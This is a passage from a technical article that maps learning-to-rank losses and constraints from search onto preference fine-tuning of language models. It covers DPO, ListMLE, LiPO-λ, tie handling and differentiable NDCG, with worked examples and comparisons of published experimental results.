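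The guarantee holds only if users click as the model assumes. Gupta's second method, proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO), does not need that assumption. It compares each document's weight in the ranking metric under the new and old rankers, and stops rewarding changes once the ratio leaves a set range. With the discount used in NDCG, moving a document from rank 4 to rank 2 multiplies its weight by 1.46, and moving it to rank 1 multiplies it by 2.32. If the upper limit is 1.5, training rewards moving a promising document to rank 2, but moving it on to rank 1 adds almost no further reward. The limit does not depend on clicks, and in simulations PRPO prevented any notable drop in performance even when the clicks were deliberately misleading.

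PRPO adapts the clipping in PPO, the algorithm that trained InstructGPT. For an action with a positive reward $R$, PPO's objective is the smaller of

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\,R\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1+\epsilon)R$$

so making the action still more likely earns nothing once the ratio passes $1+\epsilon$. For language models, the action is usually a single token, which avoids multiplying 200 ratios.

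| Constraint | What it limits | Compared with | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure-based risk | Each document's share of exposure | The ranker that collected the clicks | A penalty that shrinks as data accumulates |
| PRPO | Each document's weight in the metric | The ranker that collected the clicks | No reward for going past a set ratio |
| PPO clipping | The probability of each action | The policy that wrote the latest batch | No reward for going past a set ratio |
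| KL penalty | The distribution over whole responses | The reference policy | A penalty with weight $\beta$ |

PPO's clipping restricts each update, but many small updates can take the policy far from its starting point, so RLHF also uses a KL penalty to limit the total distance. Neither guarantees that the new model will be at least as good as the old one.

More preference data may not justify relaxing the KL penalty. The exposure penalty relaxes as clicks accumulate because it protects against chance errors in the estimate, which shrink with more clicks. The KL penalty also protects against flaws in the reward model, such as a bias toward flattery, and more ratings from the same people may not remove those.

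Gupta also fine-tunes diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. This work uses PPO-style clipping instead of the exposure bound. The method, leave-one-out PPO, generates several images per prompt to reduce variance in the training signal. With four images per prompt, it beat ordinary PPO and a simpler algorithm by 10 to 15 points on tests of whether objects have the right attributes, such as colours.

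### Choosing pairs when labels are expensive

When people supply the judgements, the number of labels is the main limit. Ranking researchers study how to choose comparisons as the dueling bandit problem. In each round, a system chooses two options, such as two rankers, and learns only which one the user prefers. It has to find the best option while showing users as few bad ones as possible, so it gradually stops testing options that keep losing. A company that shows users two chatbot answers side by side has the same problem. A team that pays annotators can test bad answers more freely, because no user has to rely on them.

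Active learning instead chooses the pairs whose labels should be most informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the score difference is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one response has a 90% chance of winning, so the even match gives almost three times as much information. Cai and colleagues cite several recent methods that apply active selection to DPO.

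This can be reconciled with the evidence that DPO learns poorly from close pairs. Active learning chooses pairs before anyone has labelled them, in order to improve the estimated scores, while Xiao and colleagues chose pairs after a reward model had scored every response. A team can therefore ask people to label close pairs to improve its reward model, then use that model to select well-separated pairs for training the policy. It should still avoid pairs whose responses are equally good, because labelling them improves the reward model very little. A prediction of 50% may mean that the responses are equally good or that the model cannot yet predict which is better.

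## Choosing a loss for pairs and lists of responses

Most losses for preference fine-tuning are older ranking losses applied to the policy's implicit score. Some depend only on which response is better, while others also depend on how much better it is. On single pairs without grades, most of these losses reduce to DPO, so the choice matters mainly when a prompt has three or more responses.

The table gives the losses for one prompt, roughly in the notation of Liu and colleagues. Each of the $K$ responses has an implicit score $s_k$ and a label $\psi_k$ between 0 and 1, with higher labels for better responses. Sums over $\psi_i>\psi_j$ include every pair in which response $i$ has the higher label. In the ListMLE formula, the responses are numbered from best to worst.

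| Loss | Formula | In search | In alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\sum_k(\psi_k-s_k)^2$ | Pointwise regression | Tested by Liu and colleagues |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | $-\sum_k[\psi_k\log\sigma(s_k)+(1-\psi_k)\log(1-\sigma(s_k))]$ | Pointwise classification | Tested by Liu and colleagues |
| Pairwise hinge | $\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\max(0,\,1-(s_i-s_j))$ | RankSVM | SLiC |
| Pairwise logistic | $\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\log(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$ | RankNet | DPO |
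| Softmax | $-\sum_k\frac{\psi_k}{\sum_j\psi_j}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$ | ListNet | Noise contrastive alignment |
| ListMLE | $-\sum_k\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j\ge k}e^{s_j}}$ | ListMLE | Plackett-Luce DPO, PRO |
| Lambda loss | $\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\log(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$ | LambdaRank, LambdaLoss | LiPO-λ |

### Pointwise losses

Pointwise losses such as squared error and sigmoid cross-entropy compare each score with its own label and ignore the other responses. This can work in search, where a ranker may output any number, but the implicit score is less flexible. It differs from the reward by $\beta\log Z(x)$, which remains in a pointwise loss but cancels in the other losses because they depend only on score differences.

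The implicit score also has a ceiling. Averaged over the reference policy's own responses, it cannot be above zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s_\theta]=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]\le\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]=0$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, and the last average equals 1 because the policy's probabilities sum to one.

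Liu and colleagues label each response with its average probability of beating the responses in its list, so the labels average 0.5, and squared error pulls the average score towards 0.5. With $\beta=0.05$, the value they used, a response scores 0.5 when the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to write it as the reference policy is. Typical responses from the reference policy can't become that much more likely, so if the lists are sampled from that policy, the average score can't reach 0.5. Sigmoid cross-entropy mostly avoids this problem because a label of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.

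### From RankNet to DPO

RankNet's loss for a pair, $\log(1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)})$, equals $-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$, so putting in the implicit scores gives the DPO loss. Let $o_\theta$ be the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one under the policy in training, and $o_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same odds under the reference policy. The loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log o_\theta-\log o_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

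The second term comes from the reference policy and makes the loss depend on how far the odds between the two responses have moved from their value under that policy, not on the odds themselves. Because of the substitution, training also produces a model that can write responses, and $\beta$ sets both the strength of the KL penalty and the scale of the scores.

The hinge loss stops training on a pair once the preferred response leads by 1. The logistic loss still has a gradient of 0.02 at a lead of 4, so it keeps widening gaps that are already large. SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) brought the hinge loss to language models. The original SLiC scored responses by their log-probability, while the version in the table uses the implicit score.

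Using a pairwise loss also requires choosing which pairs to take from a list. In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) distinguish three versions of DPO. The first compares only the best and worst responses, the second compares the best with each of the others, and the third compares every pair. For eight responses, these give 1, 7 and 28 pairs. Jin and colleagues use the name LambdaRank for a loss over all pairs, but their formula has no lambda weights, so it is the same as DPO on every pair.

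### Softmax and ListMLE

The softmax loss converts labels into target shares and trains the scores to match them. Labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become shares of 60%, 33% and 7%. The loss is lowest when the best response scores 0.59 above the second and the second scores 1.61 above the third. Unlike the logistic loss, it has a definite target for each gap between scores and narrows gaps that grow too large.

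However, the shares depend on where the label scale starts. Adding 1 to every label changes them to 42%, 33% and 24%. This is a problem with a reward model, because adding a constant to all its scores doesn't change the ranking of the responses or the differences between their scores. Exponentiating the labels before dividing would fix this.

If one response has a label of 1 and the rest have 0, the softmax loss becomes

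$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_{i}e^{s^-_i}}$$

This is the contrastive loss that developers commonly use to train dense retrievers, and Jin and colleagues adapted it to alignment. It pushes down each rejected response's score in proportion to that response's softmax probability. Suppose the good response scores 0 and three rejected ones score 1, 0 and −3. The gradients for the rejected responses are then 0.57, 0.21 and 0.01, so training concentrates on the hardest negative without anyone selecting it.

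ListMLE instead applies the Plackett-Luce model to the full ranking. The listwise version of DPO and Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) both use this loss. ListMLE and DPO on all pairs use the same ranking but distribute the gradient differently. With three equally scored responses, DPO on all pairs pushes the best up by 1 and the worst down by 1, and does not move the middle one. ListMLE pushes the best up by 0.67, the middle one up by 0.17 and the worst down by 0.83. The worst gets the largest push because it loses twice, first when the best is chosen from all three and again when the middle one is chosen from the remaining two.

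### Lambda weights

None of these losses depends on how much a mistake would lower NDCG. NDCG has no useful gradient, so Burges, Ragno and Le defined one directly in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (2006). Their method, LambdaRank, multiplies RankNet's gradient for each pair by the amount NDCG would change if the two documents traded places.

LiPO-λ, Liu and colleagues' preferred method, uses the corresponding change in DCG as a weight on each pair's DPO loss:

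$$\Delta_{ij}=\left|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\right|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the rank of response $i$ when responses are sorted by the current policy's implicit scores. The first factor is large when the labels differ widely, and the second is large when one response is near the top and the other is not.

For example, three responses are labelled 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the policy currently ranks them second, third and first. Their gains, $2^{\psi}-1$, are 0.866, 0.414 and 0.072. The inverse discounts for the first, second and third ranks are 1, 0.631 and 0.5.

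| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in inverse discount | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 against 0.1 | 0.794 | 0.369 | 0.293 |
| 0.5 against 0.1 | 0.342 | 0.500 | 0.171 |
| 0.9 against 0.5 | 0.452 | 0.131 | 0.059 |

Swapping the 0.9 and 0.1 responses would raise DCG from 0.825 to 1.118, a gain of 0.293, which is the weight for that pair. DPO on all pairs would weight all three pairs equally, whereas LiPO-λ gives the 0.9 and 0.1 pair, the most damaging mistake, five times the weight of the pair already in the right order.

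The weights change during training because the ranks do. The next table shows the weights for the same responses while the policy first moves the best response to the top and then corrects the order of the other two. The headings list the labels in the policy's order.

| Pair | Order 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 | Order 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | Order 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 against 0.1 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.397 |
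| 0.5 against 0.1 | 0.171 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 against 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.226 | 0.167 |

In the middle column, the only pair still in the wrong order has the smallest weight, because a mistake at the bottom of the list barely affects DCG. Weights stay above zero after the order is right, so the gradient then shrinks only because the logistic part of the loss shrinks as the score gaps widen. At the start of training, all implicit scores are zero, so the ranks and weights depend on how the software breaks ties.

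The scale of the labels also affects the weights. Search engines often use grades from 0 to 4, over which the gain rises steeply from 0 to 15. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gain rises in nearly a straight line. In the example, the gap in gain between the best and middle responses is 1.3 times the gap between the middle and worst. Multiplying the labels by 4 would raise that ratio to 3. A developer who wants training to concentrate on excellent responses should therefore tune the label scale.

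For years, no one knew of a loss that would produce LambdaRank's gradients, although Yue and Burges (2007) reported evidence in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures* that it found good solutions in practice. In 2018, Wang, Li and colleagues showed in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization* that LambdaRank minimises a well-defined loss, which belongs to a family that also includes losses with other weights.

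One alternative, nDCG2, bases the discount on the distance between two responses' ranks instead of on the ranks themselves. In the example, the weight for 0.9 against 0.1 stays at 0.293, the weight for 0.5 against 0.1 falls from 0.171 to 0.045, and the weight for 0.9 against 0.5 rises from 0.059 to 0.167. Neighbouring responses therefore count for more, even low in the list.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, used nDCG2 to improve chatbots in languages such as Korean and Swahili. For each prompt in the target language, they ranked a good answer in that language first, a good English answer second, a bad answer in the target language third and a bad English answer last. This order implies that answering well matters more than answering in the right language. They chose the gains by hand. A lambda loss can therefore combine several goals in one list, but the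 developer has to decide how much weight each goal gets.

### What the losses ignore

Liu and colleagues point out that most alignment losses treat labels of (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49) alike, even though the best response is far better than the worst in the first list and nearly equal to it in the second. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the worst response when the three implicit scores are 0, −0.5 and 0.5, which wrongly rank the worst response first. The rows are on different scales, so values can only be compared within a row.

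| Loss | Labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Pairwise hinge | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Pairwise logistic | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Softmax | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| ListMLE | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Lambda loss | 0.37 | 0.008 |

The hinge, logistic and ListMLE losses use only the order of the responses, so they separate almost equally good responses as strongly as very different ones. The lambda loss almost ignores the second list. This is sensible if the labels are roughly accurate, because a difference of 0.02 could easily be an error in the reward model. However, any errors in the size of the labels affect the lambda loss, while they affect the other losses only if they change the order.

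### Ties

A ranking loss can also go wrong when two responses are equally good. ListMLE needs a complete order, so the developer must put one of the tied responses first, and training then widens the gap between their scores even though neither is better. The pairwise and lambda losses in the table skip pairs with equal labels, but many datasets contain forced choices in which the labeller saw no real difference, and these pairs are not skipped because their labels differ.

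Many developers discard tied pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the Llama 3 team dropped pairs with similar responses and that the Qwen2 team kept only the best and worst of several samples. Discarding ties loses information, because a tie is evidence that two responses are close in quality. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.575 between how often two models tie and how far apart they are. If A wins 40 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 30, dropping the ties gives it a win rate of 57%, while counting each tie as half a win gives 55%.

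In DPO, counting a tie as half a win means training on the pair in both orders. For a lead of $m$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Its gradient is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$, which pulls the two implicit scores together and is zero when they are equal. At that point the policy keeps the reference policy's odds between the two responses, so their probabilities need not be equal.

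Chen and colleagues tested adding forced choices between similar responses to ordinary DPO. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and treated the two with the closest quality scores as a tie, labelling the slightly better one as the winner. Adding these pairs kept the policy closer to the reference policy but made its translations worse. The effect on summaries was similar but smaller.

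They then replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that include ties as an outcome. If $d$ is the first response's lead, the Rao-Kupper model gives

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

The constant $\alpha$ is a threshold below which a judge may not notice a difference. The Davidson model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning:

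$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu e^{-d/2}}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha=\log 3$ and $\nu=1$, so that equally good responses tie half the time. The table shows the probabilities when one response scores 2 higher than the other, and how strongly a recorded tie would pull the two scores together. For Bradley-Terry, the pull is calculated by counting a tie as half a win for each response.

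| Model | Win | Tie | Loss | Pull from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.88 | – | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Davidson | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

With either of the new models, adding ties no longer made the policy worse at its task and still kept it closer to the reference policy. This is a good reason to record ties when collecting judgements, though the experiments used fairly small language models and mostly automatic quality scores.

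*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) creates ties to correct content bias. The method rewrites a preferred response so that only an irrelevant feature, such as style, changes, then trains on the original and the rewrite as a tie. A tie has no effect if the policy already gives both versions the same implicit score, so the method selects the ties with the largest score gaps. In the paper's simplified model, the expected benefit of a tie with gap $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a gap of 2 should help about 76 times as much as one with a gap of 0.2. Like other methods that use rewrites, this one works only if the rewrite leaves quality unchanged.

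For lists, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, propose GraphDPO, which groups tied responses into layers. Writing $W(i)$ for the set of responses strictly worse than response $i$, its loss for that response is

$$\ell_i=-s_i+\log\Big(e^{s_i}+\sum_{j\in W(i)}e^{s_j}\Big)$$

GraphDPO averages this loss over every response that is better than at least one other. With two responses it is DPO, and with a strict ranking it is ListMLE divided by a constant. If two of four answers to a mathematics problem are correct, GraphDPO compares each correct answer with the two wrong ones but not with the other correct one. It can also handle responses that are hard to compare, such as two programs that pass the same number of tests but fail different ones.

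Unlike the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, GraphDPO doesn't push the scores of tied responses toward each other. This makes it better suited to responses that are tied only because they received the same grade. For example, two proofs graded "correct" may differ in clarity, so their shared grade is no reason to force their scores to be equal.

Near-ties are harder because the labels do give an order, but it may be wrong. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, address this by mixing the ListMLE loss for the recorded ranking with the loss for the worst possible ranking:

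$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{recorded ranking})+\rho\,\ell(\text{worst ranking})$$

The worst ranking is the reverse of the policy's current order, so sorting finds it without trying every order. With two responses and $\rho=0.1$, the loss is lowest when the preferred response leads by 2.2, and it rises if the gap widens further. This stops the policy from becoming too certain about any one ranking, but it limits certainty equally for clear differences and near-ties.

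### Training on NDCG directly

LambdaRank changes the weights on a pairwise loss and leaves NDCG unchanged. Other methods replace the sorting step in NDCG with a smooth approximation, which gives NDCG a useful gradient.

Sorting can be written as multiplication by a permutation matrix, which has a row for each position and a column for each response. Each row contains a single 1, in the column of the response at that position, and zeros elsewhere. A smooth version contains fractions instead. Zhao and colleagues build one with a method called NeuralSort. For $n$ responses with scores $\mathbf{s}$, row $i$ is

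$$\mathrm{softmax}\left[\frac{(n+1-2i)\,\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{a}}{t}\right],\qquad a_k=\sum_j\left|s_k-s_j\right|$$

where $t$ is a temperature that controls the amount of smoothing. For the responses labelled 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, with scores of 0, −0.5 and 0.5 and a temperature of 1, the matrix is:

| Position | Labelled 0.9 | Labelled 0.5 | Labelled 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
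| Second | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.08 |

The worst response, labelled 0.1, has the highest score, so it fills most of the first position, but the best response still has a 35% share. Raising the best response's score increases that share smoothly, which provides a gradient for training. At a temperature of 0.1, the worst response would fill 99% of the first position. This is closer to the true order of the scores, but small changes in score would have almost no effect until two responses were about to swap positions.

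Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, but the columns add up to 1.15, 0.93 and 0.93, so the best response counts more than once. Zhao and colleagues correct this with Sinkhorn scaling, which alternately rescales the rows and columns until each one adds up to 1. They then multiply the matrix by the gains, apply the usual discounts and train the policy to maximise the result. They have since renamed the method Permutative Preference Alignment.

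They also tested ApproxNDCG, which smooths the ranks instead of the matrix. It estimates the rank of response $j$ as

$$1+\sum_{i\ne j}\sigma\big(\alpha(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

Each response that scores well above $j$ adds almost 1 to $j$'s estimated rank, and each one that scores well below adds almost nothing. With $\alpha=1$, the three responses in the example have estimated ranks of 2.00, 2.35 and 1.65. A larger $\alpha$ brings these estimates closer to the true ranks of 2, 3 and 1.

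*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) presents Direct Ranking Preference Optimization (DRPO), which uses a sorting network. The network compares neighbouring responses and swaps those in the wrong order, alternating between two sets of neighbours until the whole list is sorted. DRPO makes each swap partial. With a steepness setting of 1, it swaps two neighbours by 50% if their scores are equal, and by 94% if the lower-placed response scores 1 higher. Multiplying the matrices for all the swaps gives a smooth permutation matrix whose rows and columns already sum to 1.

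DRPO also replaces the implicit score with the average log-probability per token, plus a margin that depends on the response's rank. Zhou and colleagues argue that a response can have a high implicit score even when the policy is unlikely to write it. But without the reference policy in the score, DPO's link to the RLHF objective no longer holds. The change also makes DRPO hard to compare with LiPO-λ, since any improvement could come from the new score instead of NDCG.

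NDCG is harder to justify in alignment than in search. Its discount reflects how users read a page of results from the top, but a chatbot user usually sees one response. Zhou and colleagues reply that people also care most about the best responses. This supports giving more weight to the top of the list, but it doesn't explain why the weight should fall with the logarithm of the rank.

### Matching the loss to the data

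The best starting point depends on what the ratings contain.

| Data | Loss to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | Pairwise logistic (DPO) | Forced choices between equally good responses |
| Full rankings without scores | Pairwise logistic on all pairs, or ListMLE | Treating small and large differences alike |
| Graded scores | Lambda loss | Errors in the size of the labels |
| One good answer among many | Softmax with one positive | Good answers among the negatives |

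With single pairs, a listwise loss adds nothing. ListMLE with two responses is DPO, and so is the softmax loss with labels of 1 and 0. The lambda loss multiplies each pair's DPO loss by 0.369 times the difference in gain, whichever response currently ranks first. If the pairs have no grades, this weight is the same for every pair, so the developer only has to choose between the logistic and hinge losses and decide how to handle ties.

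For full rankings, DPO on all pairs is safer than ListMLE because it can leave out pairs whose order is doubtful. ListMLE makes sense only when the whole order is reliable, and GraphDPO can replace it when some responses are tied. Liu and colleagues also adapted the lambda loss to rankings without scores by counting every win as certain. Three ranked responses then have labels of 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. This assumes that the gaps between the responses are equal, but a ranking gives only their order.

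Lambda losses have the clearest advantage when responses have graded scores, and LiPO-λ performed best in Liu and colleagues' own tests. However, the success of lambda losses in search may not carry over to language models, which are neural networks. *On Optimizing Top-K Metrics for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) reports that LambdaRank losses are the usual choice for rankers built from decision trees, while neural rankers more often use the softmax loss or a version of ApproxNDCG.

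The softmax loss suits a prompt with one verified answer and many wrong ones, much like a search with a single click. Liu and colleagues think it fits ordinary chat less well because several sampled responses are usually at least partly good. In that case, the loss most strongly penalizes the rejected responses that the policy scores highest, which may be the good ones. If a program can check every answer, GraphDPO avoids this problem by putting all the correct answers in the same layer.

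## What experiments comparing the losses found

Published experiments support training on more than one pair per prompt, but they give little reason to prefer a listwise loss such as ListMLE to DPO on all pairs. Lambda weights, which use graded labels, usually add a point or two. Some of the larger reported gains come from comparisons where the new method trained on more responses than the baseline, or where the baseline was poorly tuned.

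### Seven losses on the same lists

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested seven losses on T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model that was already dated. After supervised fine-tuning, the model generated eight responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared the responses in pairs to produce the labels. All seven losses used the same eight responses per prompt, and the pairwise losses used every pair.

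The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversations from an Anthropic dataset. The table shows how often the trained model's answer beat a reference answer from the dataset, according to the reward model and a separate judge, Google's PaLM 2.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 49.43% | 39.94% | 57.55% | 21.97% |
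| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 64.14% | 49.28% | 71.35% | 25.72% |
| Softmax | 75.40% | 58.60% | 73.21% | 28.87% |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.23% | 67.16% | 89.68% | 42.07% |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 88.52% | 67.09% | 91.11% | 44.80% |
| ListMLE | 88.27% | 67.13% | 90.61% | 43.25% |
| Lambda loss (LiPO-λ) | 90.60% | 68.26% | 92.60% | 47.90% |

LiPO-λ scored highest in every column. PaLM 2's judgments are a better test than the reward model's scores, because the reward model also labeled the training data and Liu and colleagues used it to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep. With PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ led DPO by only 1.2 points on summaries. This lead could be due to chance, since each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.1 points. The 3.1-point lead on dialogue is clearer. The intervals are about as wide as you would expect from sampling error alone with roughly 6,000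 test summaries, so they probably don't include variation between training runs.

The two pointwise losses and the softmax loss did much worse than the others, but the experiment may exaggerate their weakness. Liu and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$ for every loss. At that setting, squared error requires scores that the policy can't reach. The softmax loss stops widening the score gap between responses labelled 0.9 and 0.1 once that gap reaches 2.2, while the logistic loss keeps widening it. A smaller $\beta$ would let the policy change more before the softmax loss reached its target, so the best $\beta$ for one loss may be a poor choice for another.

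Liu and colleagues also asked people to choose the best of three answers, shown in random order without the models' names. Three raters judged each set, and the majority decided. The percentages don't add up to 100 because some sets had no winner.

| Task and size of policy | DPO | ListMLE | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770 million parameters | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| Dialogue, 770 million parameters | 20% | 20% | 27% |
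| Summaries, 11 billion parameters | 25% | 19% | 27% |

Raters strongly preferred the small LiPO-λ model's summaries, although PaLM 2's evaluation had shown little difference. The results may differ because the raters compared the three models directly, while PaLM 2 compared each model with the reference summary. With the larger policy, LiPO-λ's lead over DPO among raters fell from 21 points to 2. In PaLM 2's evaluation, the larger LiPO-λ model led by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue.

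Liu and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out why LiPO-λ did better. In the first, they varied the number of responses per prompt. Most losses improved with more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ improved steadily up to eight. In the second, they replaced parts of the lambda weight with constants. Holding the difference in gain constant removes the information about how much better one response is, while holding the difference in discount constant removes the information about where the policy ranks the two responses. Holding both constant gives DPO on all pairs. The full weight worked best on both tasks, which suggests that the grades and the ranks both help.

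The LiPO experiments also included training on OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people had ranked three responses to each prompt without grading them. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference answers, DPO 25.5% and ListMLE 23.5%. LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three of the 155 test prompts, which is too few to show whether lambda weights help when labels contain only an order.

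### Why two papers disagree about ListMLE

Liu and colleagues found that ListMLE did no better than DPO trained on all pairs. A year later, Jin and colleagues reported that ListMLE was the best of four losses for Gemma 2 2B, but not for Mistral 7B. They trained each model for three rounds, sampling new responses each round. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges.

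| Loss | Responses per prompt | Gemma, GPT-4 judge | Gemma, Llama judge | Mistral, GPT-4 judge | Mistral, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 36.39% | 47.03% | 21.14% | 27.04% |
| DPO on one pair | 2 | 41.39% | 55.06% | 36.43% | 49.75% |
| Softmax with one positive | 4 | 43.41% | 60.44% | 38.44% | 52.03% |
| "LambdaRank" | 4 | 43.76% | 58.73% | 40.29% | 51.98% |
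| ListMLE | 4 | 49.77% | 63.05% | 38.02% | 48.84% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that listwise losses generally beat pairwise ones. But DPO used two responses per prompt, while the other losses used four. Their "LambdaRank" is actually DPO on all pairs, which makes it a fairer baseline for ListMLE than DPO on one pair. With GPT-4 as the judge, ListMLE beat "LambdaRank" by 6.0 points on Gemma but lost to it by 2.3 points on Mistral. With Llama as the judge, ListMLE did worse on Mistral than even one-pair DPO.

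Their main experiments provide four more comparisons. The policy generated ten responses per prompt, and training used four of the best and worst. The win rates are again length-controlled.

| Starting model | Reward model | Softmax | "LambdaRank" | ListMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | LLM-Blender | 31.6% | 34.9% | 31.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | LLM-Blender | 32.7% | 32.9% | 29.7% |
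| Mistral 7B base | FsfairX | 41.5% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | FsfairX | 43.0% | 41.9% | 39.6% |

ListMLE never came first and was last in three of the four rows. Switching from LLM-Blender to FsfairX, a stronger reward model, raised five of the six scores by more than 5 points. Within a row, scores differed by 3 to 6 points between losses, so the quality of the labels usually mattered more than the choice of loss.

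The disagreement therefore comes mostly from the Gemma 2 2B results. Sampling new responses each round can't explain it alone, since Jin and colleagues did the same with Mistral, where ListMLE did not stand out. ListMLE's raw win rate on Gemma was 62.05%, only 1.5 points above that of "LambdaRank", so much of its length-controlled lead probably came from giving shorter answers. Only repeated training runs could show whether the rest of the lead is a real effect or chance.

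The difference in the number of responses also makes it harder to interpret the paper's main result, an average relative improvement of 38.9% on AlpacaEval 2. With the base model and LLM-Blender, for example, "LambdaRank" scored 34.9% and iterative DPO 18.9%. But iterative DPO learned from two responses per prompt, while the new method could choose from ten. Jin and colleagues also describe a search over five sampling temperatures for their method but not for iterative DPO. These results support the procedure as a whole but don't show how much the loss contributed.

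### Training on NDCG

Zhou and colleagues made more useful comparisons in their paper on DRPO, which trains on a smooth version of NDCG. For each prompt, taken from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, they used a list of eight responses. Six came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model and two from the original dataset, and a reward model scored all eight. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the one people had preferred in the dataset.

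| Method | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Qwen1.5 1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on one pair | 28.3% ± 3.4 | 47.6% ± 3.3 |
| DPO on all pairs | 33.9% ± 1.0 | 56.2% ± 1.6 |
| ListMLE | 35.7% ± 6.6 | 55.1% ± 4.7 |
| LiPO-λ | 35.6% ± 4.3 | 63.0% ± 2.6 |
| NDCG loss with the implicit score | 38.3% ± 3.4 | – |
| DRPO | 42.8% ± 5.0 | 69.1% ± 3.3 |

DRPO beat LiPO-λ by 7.2 points on the smaller model and 6.1 on the larger one. However, DRPO also replaces the usual implicit score. With that score kept, its NDCG loss led LiPO-λ by only 2.7 points on the smaller model. In the reward model evaluation, the two were almost level, at 53.9% and 53.7%. Most of DRPO's advantage therefore seems to come from the new score.

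The shape of the discount made little difference. Zhou and colleagues tried dividing each response's gain by the square root of its rank, the rank itself, the rank squared and the usual logarithm. GPT-4 win rates ranged from 40.4% to 43.4%, with error margins of 4 or 5 points. The logarithm was designed for readers of search results, and alignment doesn't seem to depend on it.

In the same paper, PRO and the listwise version of DPO both use the ListMLE loss, but on the larger model PRO scored 37.6% and listwise DPO scored 55.1%. That gap is wider than the one between DPO on all pairs and DRPO, so a result for one implementation of a loss may not apply to another.

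Zhao and colleagues also report that Ordinal Preference Optimization, which trains on a smooth version of NDCG, beat pairwise and listwise baselines on Qwen2 0.5B and Mistral 7B. They evaluated the outputs with the same reward model that labelled their data, but also with a second reward model and GPT-4.

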